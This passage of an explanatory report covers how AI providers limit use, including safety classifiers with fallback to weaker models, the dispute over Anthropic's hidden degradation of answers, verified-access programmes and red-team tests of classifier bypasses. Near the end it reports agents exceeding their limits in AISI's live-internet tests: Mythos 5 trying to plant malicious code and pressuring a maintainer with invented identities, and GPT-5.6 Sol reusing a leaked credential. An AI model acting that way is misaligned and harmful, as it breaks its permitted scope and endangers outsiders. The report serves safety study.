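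In September 2021 China tightened the rule to one hour, from 8 pm to 9 pm, on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays, or three hours in an ordinary week. Zendle and colleagues found a similar result for this period too, but an industry survey suggests a large improvement. Gamma Data's *2024中国游戏产业未成年人保护报告* (2024) reports that 75.1% of minors played for three hours a week or less, up 37.2 percentage points, and attributes the increase to the measures of the previous three years.

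Gamma Data produced the report with the games committee of a Chinese publishing association, using more than 5,000 questionnaires for parents and children. Families may understate play that breaks the rules, and the industry benefits from appearing to comply. But the survey looked specifically at minors, which the Unity data could not do. Both results could be true if the stricter rule reduced many children's ordinary play but had little effect on the heaviest players or on children using adults' accounts. Even by the survey's figures, about a quarter of minors played for more than three hours a week.

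These findings apply only loosely to AI companions. A teenager who reaches the limit on a companion app may be able to ask a general chatbot to play a similar character, and a schoolchild has more reasons to open a chatbot than a game. OpenAI's launch announcement contains no figures on whether break reminders shorten teenagers' use, although the company promises to measure and publish what it learns. Character.AI's cap on chat time was in place too briefly, and changed too much, to provide a clean test.

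### Age checks, privacy and weak limits

Making a child's time limit harder to avoid usually means collecting more personal information about the child. A provider can ask for identity documents to establish age, repeat the check to catch borrowed accounts, and share records with other providers to count the child's total use.

Age checks also reduce adults' privacy. In the worked example, 4.5 million adults would have to prove their age to leave the teen version, and OpenAI may ask for identity documents in some places. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has defended the trade-off. CyberGuy's *ChatGPT adds parental controls for teens* quotes him as writing, "We prioritize safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens". But storing identity documents alongside private conversations can make a data breach more harmful.

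China's gaming rules require companies to check players' real identities, but the Gamma Data report lists leaked or poorly protected adult identity details as a remaining weakness. Children can use these details to play as adults, and the exposure can also harm the adults they belong to. China's rules on human-like AI require providers to protect privacy while identifying minors, but don't specify how to resolve the conflict between the two.

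A weaker limit, such as a break reminder that users set themselves, avoids much of this burden. Users have no reason to lie about their age or open a second account to avoid a reminder they chose, and the provider only has to count time on an account it already runs. Such a limit can help people who lose track of time, or who decide in the afternoon that they don't want to be chatting at midnight. It can also give a parent and child an agreed rule, even if the child could find a way around it.

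The people who most need a limit may be the least likely to set one or obey it. YouTube and TikTok show teenagers bedtime reminders, but Fast Company Middle East's *YouTube is doubling down on ‘bedtime’ reminders. Do they work?* points out that users can scroll past them. A teenager who depends on an AI companion for comfort has a stronger reason to press "Continue" than someone who has lost track of time. For that teenager, Character.AI's removal of open-ended chat for minors is likely to matter more than any reminder, if the company has judged the user's age correctly.

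## Classifiers that block a request or pass it to a weaker model

Quotas and time limits apply regardless of what people ask an AI system to do. To restrict particular uses, such as writing software for a cyberattack, a provider has to examine the content of requests, usually with a safety classifier. Dangerous requests are so rare that most of the requests a classifier flags are harmless. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic passed flagged requests to weaker models. When a flag is a mistake, this is less disruptive than a refusal because the user still gets an answer. The method works only if the weaker model is safe enough to answer flagged requests.

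### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 why a web server keeps crashing and attaches the server's log file. Because Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, text written by somebody else in the log can trigger a fallback, even if the programmer's question is harmless.

The cybersecurity check has two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. First, a probe screens all traffic for signs of cyber activity in the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. The probe sends suspicious conversations to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block. Because the second model checks only flagged conversations, Anthropic can use a slower, more careful one. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the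 most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that upgrades earlier in 2026 made the company's filtering more reliable and much cheaper.

Anthropic trained the cybersecurity classifiers on examples of prohibited exchanges, which it altered to resemble the bypass attempts that worried it most. It then added attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, since these make large-scale abuse possible.

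In the Claude app, the programmer's request can end in several ways:

- If the classifiers find nothing, Fable 5 answers.
- If they flag the request before the answer starts, the app sends it to an Opus model and tells the programmer. The conversation stays on Opus until the programmer switches back.
- If the Opus model's own safeguards also block the request, the programmer gets no answer.
- If they flag the answer while Fable 5 is writing it, Fable 5 stops partway.

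Blocking partway through is important in long tasks, where a harmful purpose may become clear only after a while. One of Anthropic's tests used ExploitBench, in which a model has up to 300 turns to try to build working attacks on part of the Chrome browser. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, seldom at the start and after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic says in its launch announcement that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on its cyber evaluations, none of which involved trying to evade the safeguards.

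### Which subjects trigger which response

The restrictions differ between models because Anthropic sets them according to what each model can do. The help pages for Fable 5 and 5.1 and for Opus 5 and 5.5 gave these responses in October 2026:

| Subject | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology with possible weapons uses | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback, and safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 |
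| Building frontier language models | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | An Opus model may answer | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

Two models can use the same fallback for the same subject but differ in which requests trigger it. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that cybersecurity requests fall back less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. Opus 5 users can scan source code for vulnerabilities and fix them without triggering a fallback, while Fable 5 users who work in security should expect frequent fallbacks.

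By late November the routes for cybersecurity and biology were still the same in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for the newest version.

OpenAI used a similar arrangement before Fable 5 was released. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its risk framework. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cyber work. At first OpenAI applied many of these checks to whole accounts, but it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. Affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining an identity-checked programme.

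For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI gave users more control over the switch to a weaker model. When a request about cybersecurity or biology needs an extra check, the answer pauses, then either continues or ends with a message that OpenAI can't show the content. During the pause, the user may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI says this control will not switch models silently. A user who sends many risky-looking requests may temporarily face extra checks on every request, even on unrelated subjects.

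### What differs on the API

If a business using the API has not configured a fallback, a flagged request stops and the business receives a refusal, usually with a category such as cybersecurity or biology. The category helps the business distinguish a classifier's block from a refusal by the model itself.

A business has to request fallback in every call to the model, because Anthropic provides no account-wide setting. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that features such as retry buttons often build their own requests and can omit the fallback instruction. In a product that runs several agents at once, only the agent whose request is blocked moves to the weaker model, so the agents can end up working at different levels of ability without the operator having planned it.

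If a classifier blocks an answer partway through and the business has turned on Anthropic's automatic fallback, the weaker model continues from the unfinished text. The customer keeps what Fable 5 has already written, which is convenient when the flag is a mistake. But if the request is dangerous, a late flag can limit only the rest of the answer.

The API records which model produced each answer. A business that logs only the model it requested will misjudge Fable 5's performance, because some of the answers came from Opus. The business's customers may not know about the switch unless the business passes on the notice.

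### Why most flags are false

Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged requests are harmful, or about one in 106. The classifier is right about 99% of all requests, but there are so many harmless requests that even a small error rate produces far more false flags than true ones. Statisticians call the share of harmful requests the base rate. If b is the base rate, t the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are correct is

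bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

Half of the flags in this example would be correct if the classifier wrongly flagged only about one in 10,500 harmless requests. The provider could flag fewer harmless requests by demanding stronger evidence before each flag, but would then miss more harmful ones. It could also try to improve the classifier.

A two-stage check is one way to do that. Suppose the probe catches 98 of the 100 harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, or 49,995. The second model then reads about 50,000 requests instead of a million. If it flags 97% of the harmful requests it reads and 2% of the harmless ones, the system still catches 95 harmful requests, and false flags fall from 9,999 to about 1,000, though they still outnumber the correct ones.

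A flag is therefore poor evidence that a particular user means harm. The single-stage classifier flags about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one, so banning everyone it flags would punish many innocent users. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that a notice alone doesn't mean the company has found a violation.

### What fallback saves

Suppose a user with a harmless request values the weaker model's answer at 80% of the stronger model's. Refusing the 9,999 harmless requests in the example loses the full value of 9,999 answers. Passing them to the weaker model loses a fifth of that, or as much as about 2,000 refusals. For the same total loss to these users, the provider can flag five times as many harmless requests, so it can set a more cautious threshold and miss fewer dangerous ones.

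The 80% is an assumption, and the real figure varies with the difficulty of the work. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of realistic programming tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and Fable 5 scored 80%. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, another programming test, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and Fable 5 scored 29.3%. A user with a routine question may hardly notice a fallback to Opus, but a user who chose Fable 5 because the problem was too hard for Opus loses most of the benefit of that choice.

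Benchmarks also give some idea of how much fallback lowers performance. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer classifiers, and Anthropic attributes some of the small differences between their scores to the safeguards. On SWE-bench Pro the difference was only 0.3 percentage points. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. If the safeguards caused the whole difference between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on that test, they removed about 70% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8.

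### When the weaker model is safe enough

Refusing a harmful request protects against it however capable the provider's other models are. Fallback sends the request to another model, so it protects only if that model lacks the dangerous ability or has safeguards that stop the request. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) gave the rationale for Fable 5's original design, which was that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning capabilities to complete the high-risk requests passed to it.

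Anthropic's own tests support this much more for some tasks than for others. Mythos 5 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 88.4% of trials, while Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. A fallback to Opus 4.8 would therefore give an attacker much less help with writing an attack, but only slightly less with reproducing a known flaw. Accordingly, Anthropic claims only that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does.

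The right fallback also depends on the subject. At launch, Fable 5 sent biology requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later moved them to Opus 5, which it judged worse than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to new dangers. Opus 5.5 is better at biology, so Anthropic gave it its own biology fallback.

Cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic has released several stronger models. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, yet the model needs a fallback for them. If newer models keep crossing the same threshold, honest users whose requests are flagged will get an increasingly outdated model, and being wrongly flagged will become more like being refused. Anthropic could avoid this by giving more users access to versions with fewer limits or by making its classifiers more precise.

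Falling back to a weaker model works less well against distillation, because someone collecting a model's reasoning to train a competitor can use the weaker model's reasoning too. Zhipu's staff apparently did this when they turned to Opus 4.6. This may be why Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 completely block attempts to extract their reasoning.

### Fable 5's safety margin

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, based on its own early data. The figure is a share of sessions, which can each contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and each request had the same independent chance of being flagged, flagging about one request in 390 would affect 5% of sessions. The classifier in the worked example, with its 1% error rate, would interrupt 18% of such sessions.

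In practice, flags aren't spread evenly across customers. A novelist might never see one, while a virologist could see one in every session, and an average across all customers doesn't show that difference. The day after launch, a writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to a weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

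Anthropic had made the biology classifier broad on purpose because, it said, harmless and harmful research can involve the same steps. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. People who want to build weapons can use this overlap to make their work look ordinary. The company estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months.

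Biology requests range from clearly harmless, through research that could serve either medicine or weapons, to clearly harmful. The classifier draws a boundary within this range, and every request beyond it falls back to a weaker model. Anthropic wanted to stop both the harmful requests and the research in the middle. At launch, it set the boundary well inside the harmless part of the range, so that an error in judging a request would be less likely to let through something dangerous. The safety margin consists of the harmless requests between the boundary and the research in the middle.

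To narrow the margin, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", its written rules on which content to restrict, and described harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then generated new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic announced the new classifier on 7 August 2026 and reported that biology fallbacks had fallen by 85% in its own testing. Users of Claude's own apps got it first, so for a time the same model was more restricted for customers using it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

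If the new classifier still catches every dangerous or dual-use request that the old one caught, the 85% figure means that at least that share of the old biology fallbacks were for requests Anthropic didn't want to restrict. But the company didn't publish how many dangerous requests each classifier missed, so outsiders can't check that assumption.

Professional biologists gained much less than other users, and Anthropic said the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

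### The dispute over hidden limits

In its launch system card of 9 June 2026, Anthropic described Fable 5's hidden limit on requests about developing frontier language models (the most advanced general models). Anthropic later replaced the passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves it.

In the original passage, Anthropic listed three methods for weakening the answers:

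- It could alter the user's prompt.
- It could apply steering vectors, which adjust the model's activations as it runs.
- It could use a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small number of the model's parameters.

Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so the limits could affect a large share of those organisations' requests. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, including all the affected requests, the limits would affect 30% of their requests. AI laboratories probably send more traffic than an average customer, which would lower the percentage.

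Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because it worried about accelerating other developers who would build similarly risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", although it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic argued that a technical limit was also needed because a contract is least effective against developers who are willing to break it.

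Anthropic also had a practical reason for keeping the safeguard secret. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so developers have to spend time making it robust. Anthropic thought it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

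Critics objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected several of their arguments. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a research tool in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase its power without stopping the frontier from advancing. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that the limits would hold back work on using AI against cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

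Lambert and Ball objected mainly to the secrecy, while Howard's and Neyshabur's objections also applied to an openly announced restriction. Late on 10 June, Anthropic announced the move to visible fallback, which addressed only the secrecy. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction. Instead, Anthropic later extended it to Opus 5.5. The current version covers narrow tasks such as designing specialised AI chips and building systems that train one model across many computers, and Anthropic says it shouldn't affect most AI research.

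Early prototypes of the hidden limit also caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, which Anthropic investigated partly because the model showed signs of apparent distress. The company says the version it launched did not increase those signs.

### What visible and hidden limits each gain and lose

Visible limits give more information to everyone, including people trying to defeat them.

| | Visible fallback | Hidden reduction in quality |
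|---|---|---|
| Honest user with a false positive | Can complain or use another tool | May rely on a poor answer |
| Person testing the limit | Learns something from every block | Gets much less feedback |
| Researcher measuring the model | Can separate the weaker model's answers | Cannot tell which results are affected |
| Outsider checking the provider | Can track changes in the fallback rate | Has to trust the provider's figures |

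A hidden limit may produce fewer false positives, as Anthropic claimed, but each one can do more damage. A programmer who sees a fallback knows to check the answer or try again elsewhere, while one who unknowingly receives a deliberately weakened answer may build on it for weeks. Understanding AI reports that critics worried a hidden limit could distort the measurements of academics who test models.

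Visible limits can also inconvenience honest users. When Anthropic abandoned the hidden limits, its spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the new classifiers. If attackers can probe a classifier, they can look for requests just outside its boundary, so it needs to block a wider range of requests.

Providers can discourage probing without hiding the limit by charging for blocked requests. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that a classifier blocked before any answer appeared, so testing the boundary repeatedly cost little. By September it was charging for these blocks in biology, distillation and frontier model development, to "disrupt coordinated attacks" on its safeguards. Anthropic says these areas have the fewest false positives. Cybersecurity blocks remained free, which suggests that the company still expected to stop a larger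 share of honest users there.

A provider can also disclose a limit but hide each use of it. Anthropic in effect did this at first. It described the limit on page 13 of the system card, and readers could object to the policy in general, but they could not tell whether it had affected their own work. OpenAI's rerouting briefly had a milder version of this problem. OpenAI initially told users about the switch to GPT-5.2 only in a test version of its command-line tool, although API customers could see in their logs which model had answered.

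### How well the classifiers have resisted attack

Outside testers have found Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers hard to defeat for long, complex tasks but easier for single answers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the final launch version. Within a few hours, they got answers to individual questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably make it complete a long one.

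AISI described these as interim results and was still working on the attack when Fable 5 launched. It also warned against comparing the time taken with times from its tests of other models, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

Anthropic's safeguards did better in other tests. By 5 June, a public competition had attracted about 100,000 attempts, which the company estimated at around 1,000 hours of effort. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks most or all restricted tasks, and only two attempts defeated the safeguards on a single task. None of the 2,000 submissions to a private competition succeeded. Among the specialist firms Anthropic engaged, Trajectory Labs got past the safeguards on one realistic attack task and several simpler ones, while 10a Labs and ALICE completed none of their assigned tasks.

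These tests were less demanding than real attacks in some respects. Participants in the competitions couldn't connect their own software to the model, so they couldn't automate attacks on a large scale. The public competition and most of the specialist tests used a version of Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5. Anthropic chose the outside firms, set most of the tasks and published the findings.

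Fable 5's classifiers did much better than earlier ones in Anthropic's internal comparison. With each model's normal safeguards in place, an automated attacker completed 73% of a set of short offensive tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Opus 4.8 is also Fable 5's fallback model, so a determined attacker could still get help from it with many simple tasks.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but acknowledged that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. The company's figure of over 99% for the classifier it trained after the June bypass covers only the reported technique, so it can't be used to predict performance against new techniques.

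Even a 1% failure rate can matter if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but a provider still needs to notice repeated flags from the same person and respond before an attempt succeeds. OpenAI's temporary checks on whole accounts do this automatically. They can also slow down honest security researchers, whose ordinary work produces the same pattern of flags.

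## Exemptions for verified users and testers

A classifier evaluates a request mainly by its content, but in security work a defender and an attacker may send the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to find vulnerabilities in code, which could help someone repair the code or attack it. With verified access, the provider checks who applicants are and what work they do, then gives those it approves the same model, or a similar one, with fewer restrictions.

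Some organisations that test models for dangerous abilities also get exemptions, because they need to know what a model can do when nothing blocks it.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Mythos 5 is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, sold at the same price. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, it gave members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that defend important software, access to Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Glasswing began in April with about 50 partners and that Anthropic announced in June it was adding about 150 more.

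Anthropic says that Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback. Most users would therefore gain little from an exemption, but a security team whose ordinary work triggers the classifiers would gain a great deal.

Exemptions can also cover one subject and leave the others restricted. Anthropic planned a version for biologists that removed the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes the resulting Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified organisations access to the company's most capable models for internal research and development.

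### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, and now runs it under the name Daybreak. In August it introduced two tiers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue removed the system-level safeguards that screened cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, then its leading model for such work. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI had trained further to refuse less and perform better at some specialised tasks.

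OpenAI measured how often each version completed advanced requests, such as combining several software flaws into one attack:

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Nearly all the difference on this test came from further training. Removing the external screening had almost no effect because Sol's own trained refusals remained. The test doesn't show how useful Blue is, since OpenAI intends that tier for less risky work such as analysing malware and checking repairs.

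Blue has become less useful as OpenAI's models have improved. By late November, OpenAI offered Blue users fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol or the GPT-6.2 models. Getting fewer refusals on those models required Red, which, with a few exceptions, is open only to organisations. The newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval even within Red.

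### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, step by step

Anthropic's programme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, and building tools for this | Organisations | Up to 75 |
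| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the process as it stood in early December:

1. **Application.** An owner or administrator applies once for the whole organisation and describes its security work. Independent researchers apply for themselves.
2. **Identity check.** Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Red Team applicants need evidence of competence, such as a testing accreditation or public credit for finding a vulnerability.
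3. **Account security.** Organisations applying for Defense Access must attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. The higher tiers add requirements such as background checks and company-controlled devices.
4. **Review.** Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks. It reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government and sets no target time.
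5. **Activation.** On most products, approval alone changes nothing. An administrator has to assign the exemption to particular staff or to a workspace. If an organisation exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose the exemption until it is back within the limit.
6. **Monitoring.** Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data, and requires human review of activity that automated checks flag.
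7. **Withdrawal.** Anthropic can narrow or end access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. Serving customers through the exemption without separate approval is one ground for removal.

The checks rely partly on evidence and partly on trust. Anthropic can look up a business registration or an accreditation, and its console keeps a workspace inactive until certain settings meet the requirements. But applicants attest to many of their own security measures, such as background checks, and the reliability of those attestations depends on the organisation making them.

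Some organisations are also exempt from data retention, which leaves Anthropic with less evidence for finding misuse afterwards. An early application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose contracts prevented Anthropic from retaining their data. The current programme admits organisations with a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models and lets them use its models internally with no data retained.

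### What stays forbidden

Every tier of Anthropic's programme prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system so that others can't use it), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Every tier also prohibits any request with a stated malicious purpose. Safeguards on other subjects, including biology, still apply.

OpenAI requires Daybreak users to work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI said in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that its safeguards would still block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third-party systems. Neither Blue nor Red removes every refusal. Customers may not resell their access or build it into a public product.

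Some of these rules are hard to enforce automatically. A model can recognise a request for an attack tool, but it usually can't confirm that the target's owner has agreed to a test. Anthropic therefore asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. If a user lies about permission, the provider may have to rely on monitoring or a complaint from the victim to find out.

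### Restricting the capability or verifying the person

In April 2026, Anthropic limited its strongest model to a small consortium. OpenAI, meanwhile, offered a less capable model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, through a programme it was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*.

The case for restricting the capability is that nobody can reliably judge users' intentions. Identity documents prove who someone is, but an employee of a real company can still be dishonest. If only a few organisations have a dangerous ability, the provider has fewer accounts to monitor and attackers have fewer to steal. A delay also gives defenders time to repair software before similar models reach criminals, which was Anthropic's reason for Glasswing.

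This approach leaves out many people who have systems to defend, including those at hospitals, local governments and small security firms. Attackers don't need a provider's approval if they can get a comparable model elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the leading models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates.

Verification can reach far more of these defenders. It also gives the provider information that the text of a request can't supply, and a known user has more to lose from misuse than an anonymous one. But it favours people who can document their work. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) described a researcher whom Anthropic approved three hours after he applied, and suggested that the company was looking for public work tied to a specific organisation. A capable newcomer may have no such work. To get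 Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work.

Other applicants are excluded mostly for reasons other than competence. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region or to anyone under 18, and its support staff can't overturn a verification decision. In the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), possible reasons for refusal included the local legal environment and the risk that someone could force an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly served military, intelligence or police customers. Defenders in some countries may therefore be unable to get an exemption even if they can prove who they are.

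Anthropic also gives customers a model's results without direct access to the model. Since August, its Claude Security product has used Mythos 5 to scan customers' code and list vulnerabilities with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because the user can't steer the model towards an attack. This approach suits routine repairs better than open-ended research, where the user needs to ask follow-up questions.

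The two companies' approaches have since converged, and both now combine broad verification for moderate risks with tight restrictions for the greatest ones. Individuals can now apply to use Mythos models through Defense Access, while only organisations with Red approval get fewer refusals on OpenAI's newest models.

### When someone steals or misuses a verified account

An exemption makes an account more valuable to a thief, and a larger programme has more accounts to steal. If each account had an independent 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, a programme with 10,000 accounts would have about ten thefts a year on average, while a team with 25 accounts would have about a 2.5% chance of any. The real rates are unknown, but the example shows why the most permissive tiers have user limits.

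Both companies have also made verified accounts harder to steal. Individual Daybreak users need a physical security key whose secret can't be copied to another device, and they lose access if they remove the key from their account. Anthropic's seven-day limit on API keys reduces the damage from a stolen one. In a case Anthropic reported in September, criminals used a customer's key for about three weeks. Under the limit, they would have needed at least two more keys. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access stops allowing long-lived keys.

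These measures don't help if an approved employee misuses their own account, or if the provider approves the wrong person. OpenAI had to remove access from some Blue accounts after finding a technical fault in its verification process, and asked the users to reapply. Its help page does not say how many accounts were affected or whether anyone misused them. The technology site VKTR carried a headline about an unauthorised group reportedly gaining access to Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" within days of its launch.

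Monitoring may catch misuse that the checks miss, but it also creates records that attackers could steal. The Next Web pointed out that a provider's records could show which unpatched flaws security teams were studying, so a thief could learn where many organisations were vulnerable.

Providers also can't learn how a model will behave by verifying its users. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment (pursuing aims or using methods that the user didn't intend) as well as from misuse. Such a model could attack someone else's system while doing a legitimate task for an honest, authorised user.

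### Why testers need limits switched off

When a classifier blocks an answer, a tester learns that the safeguard worked, but not whether the model could have completed the task. For example, Fable 5's classifiers flagged nearly every attempt on ExploitBench, so those attempts are weak evidence of what the model can do. Testers need to know what it can do to estimate what an attacker would gain by defeating the classifiers and to judge how strong the safeguards need to be.

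A thorough evaluation therefore tests the model both with and without its safeguards. When the safeguards are off, any other barriers between the model and the outside world matter more.

### The July 2026 tests with live internet access

In July 2026 AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. The models had to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI had switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers and given the models live internet access, so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

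On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. The breakdown by model follows from its figures:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
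| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and left accounts that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol set up a server on the open internet containing attack code and reused a login credential that another company's agent had left in public. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

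The table suggests that Mythos 5 was more likely than Sol to exceed its limits in this setting, at 21% of runs against 3%. But the runs were not independent, because agents could find what others had left behind, and most of the actions came from a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often either model would exceed its limits elsewhere.

The tests can't show how many of the actions the classifiers would have prevented, because AISI kept them off throughout its comparison of two cyber ranges and several other conditions also contributed. Some prompts contained errors that made the task seem impossible within the rules, though Scientific American and AISI both note that agents sometimes exceeded their instructions even when the prompt was sound. Nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet, and AISI had no monitoring designed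 to stop a run in progress. Willison called the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled classifiers.

In a separate incident, the testing firm Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The invented name of a practice target happened to match a real website, and a model broke into that site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Working network isolation would have prevented the break-in regardless of how the model interpreted the target.

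AISI has since decided to require a specific justification for internet access and to add live monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope. These controls let testers keep the classifiers off with less danger to outsiders.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

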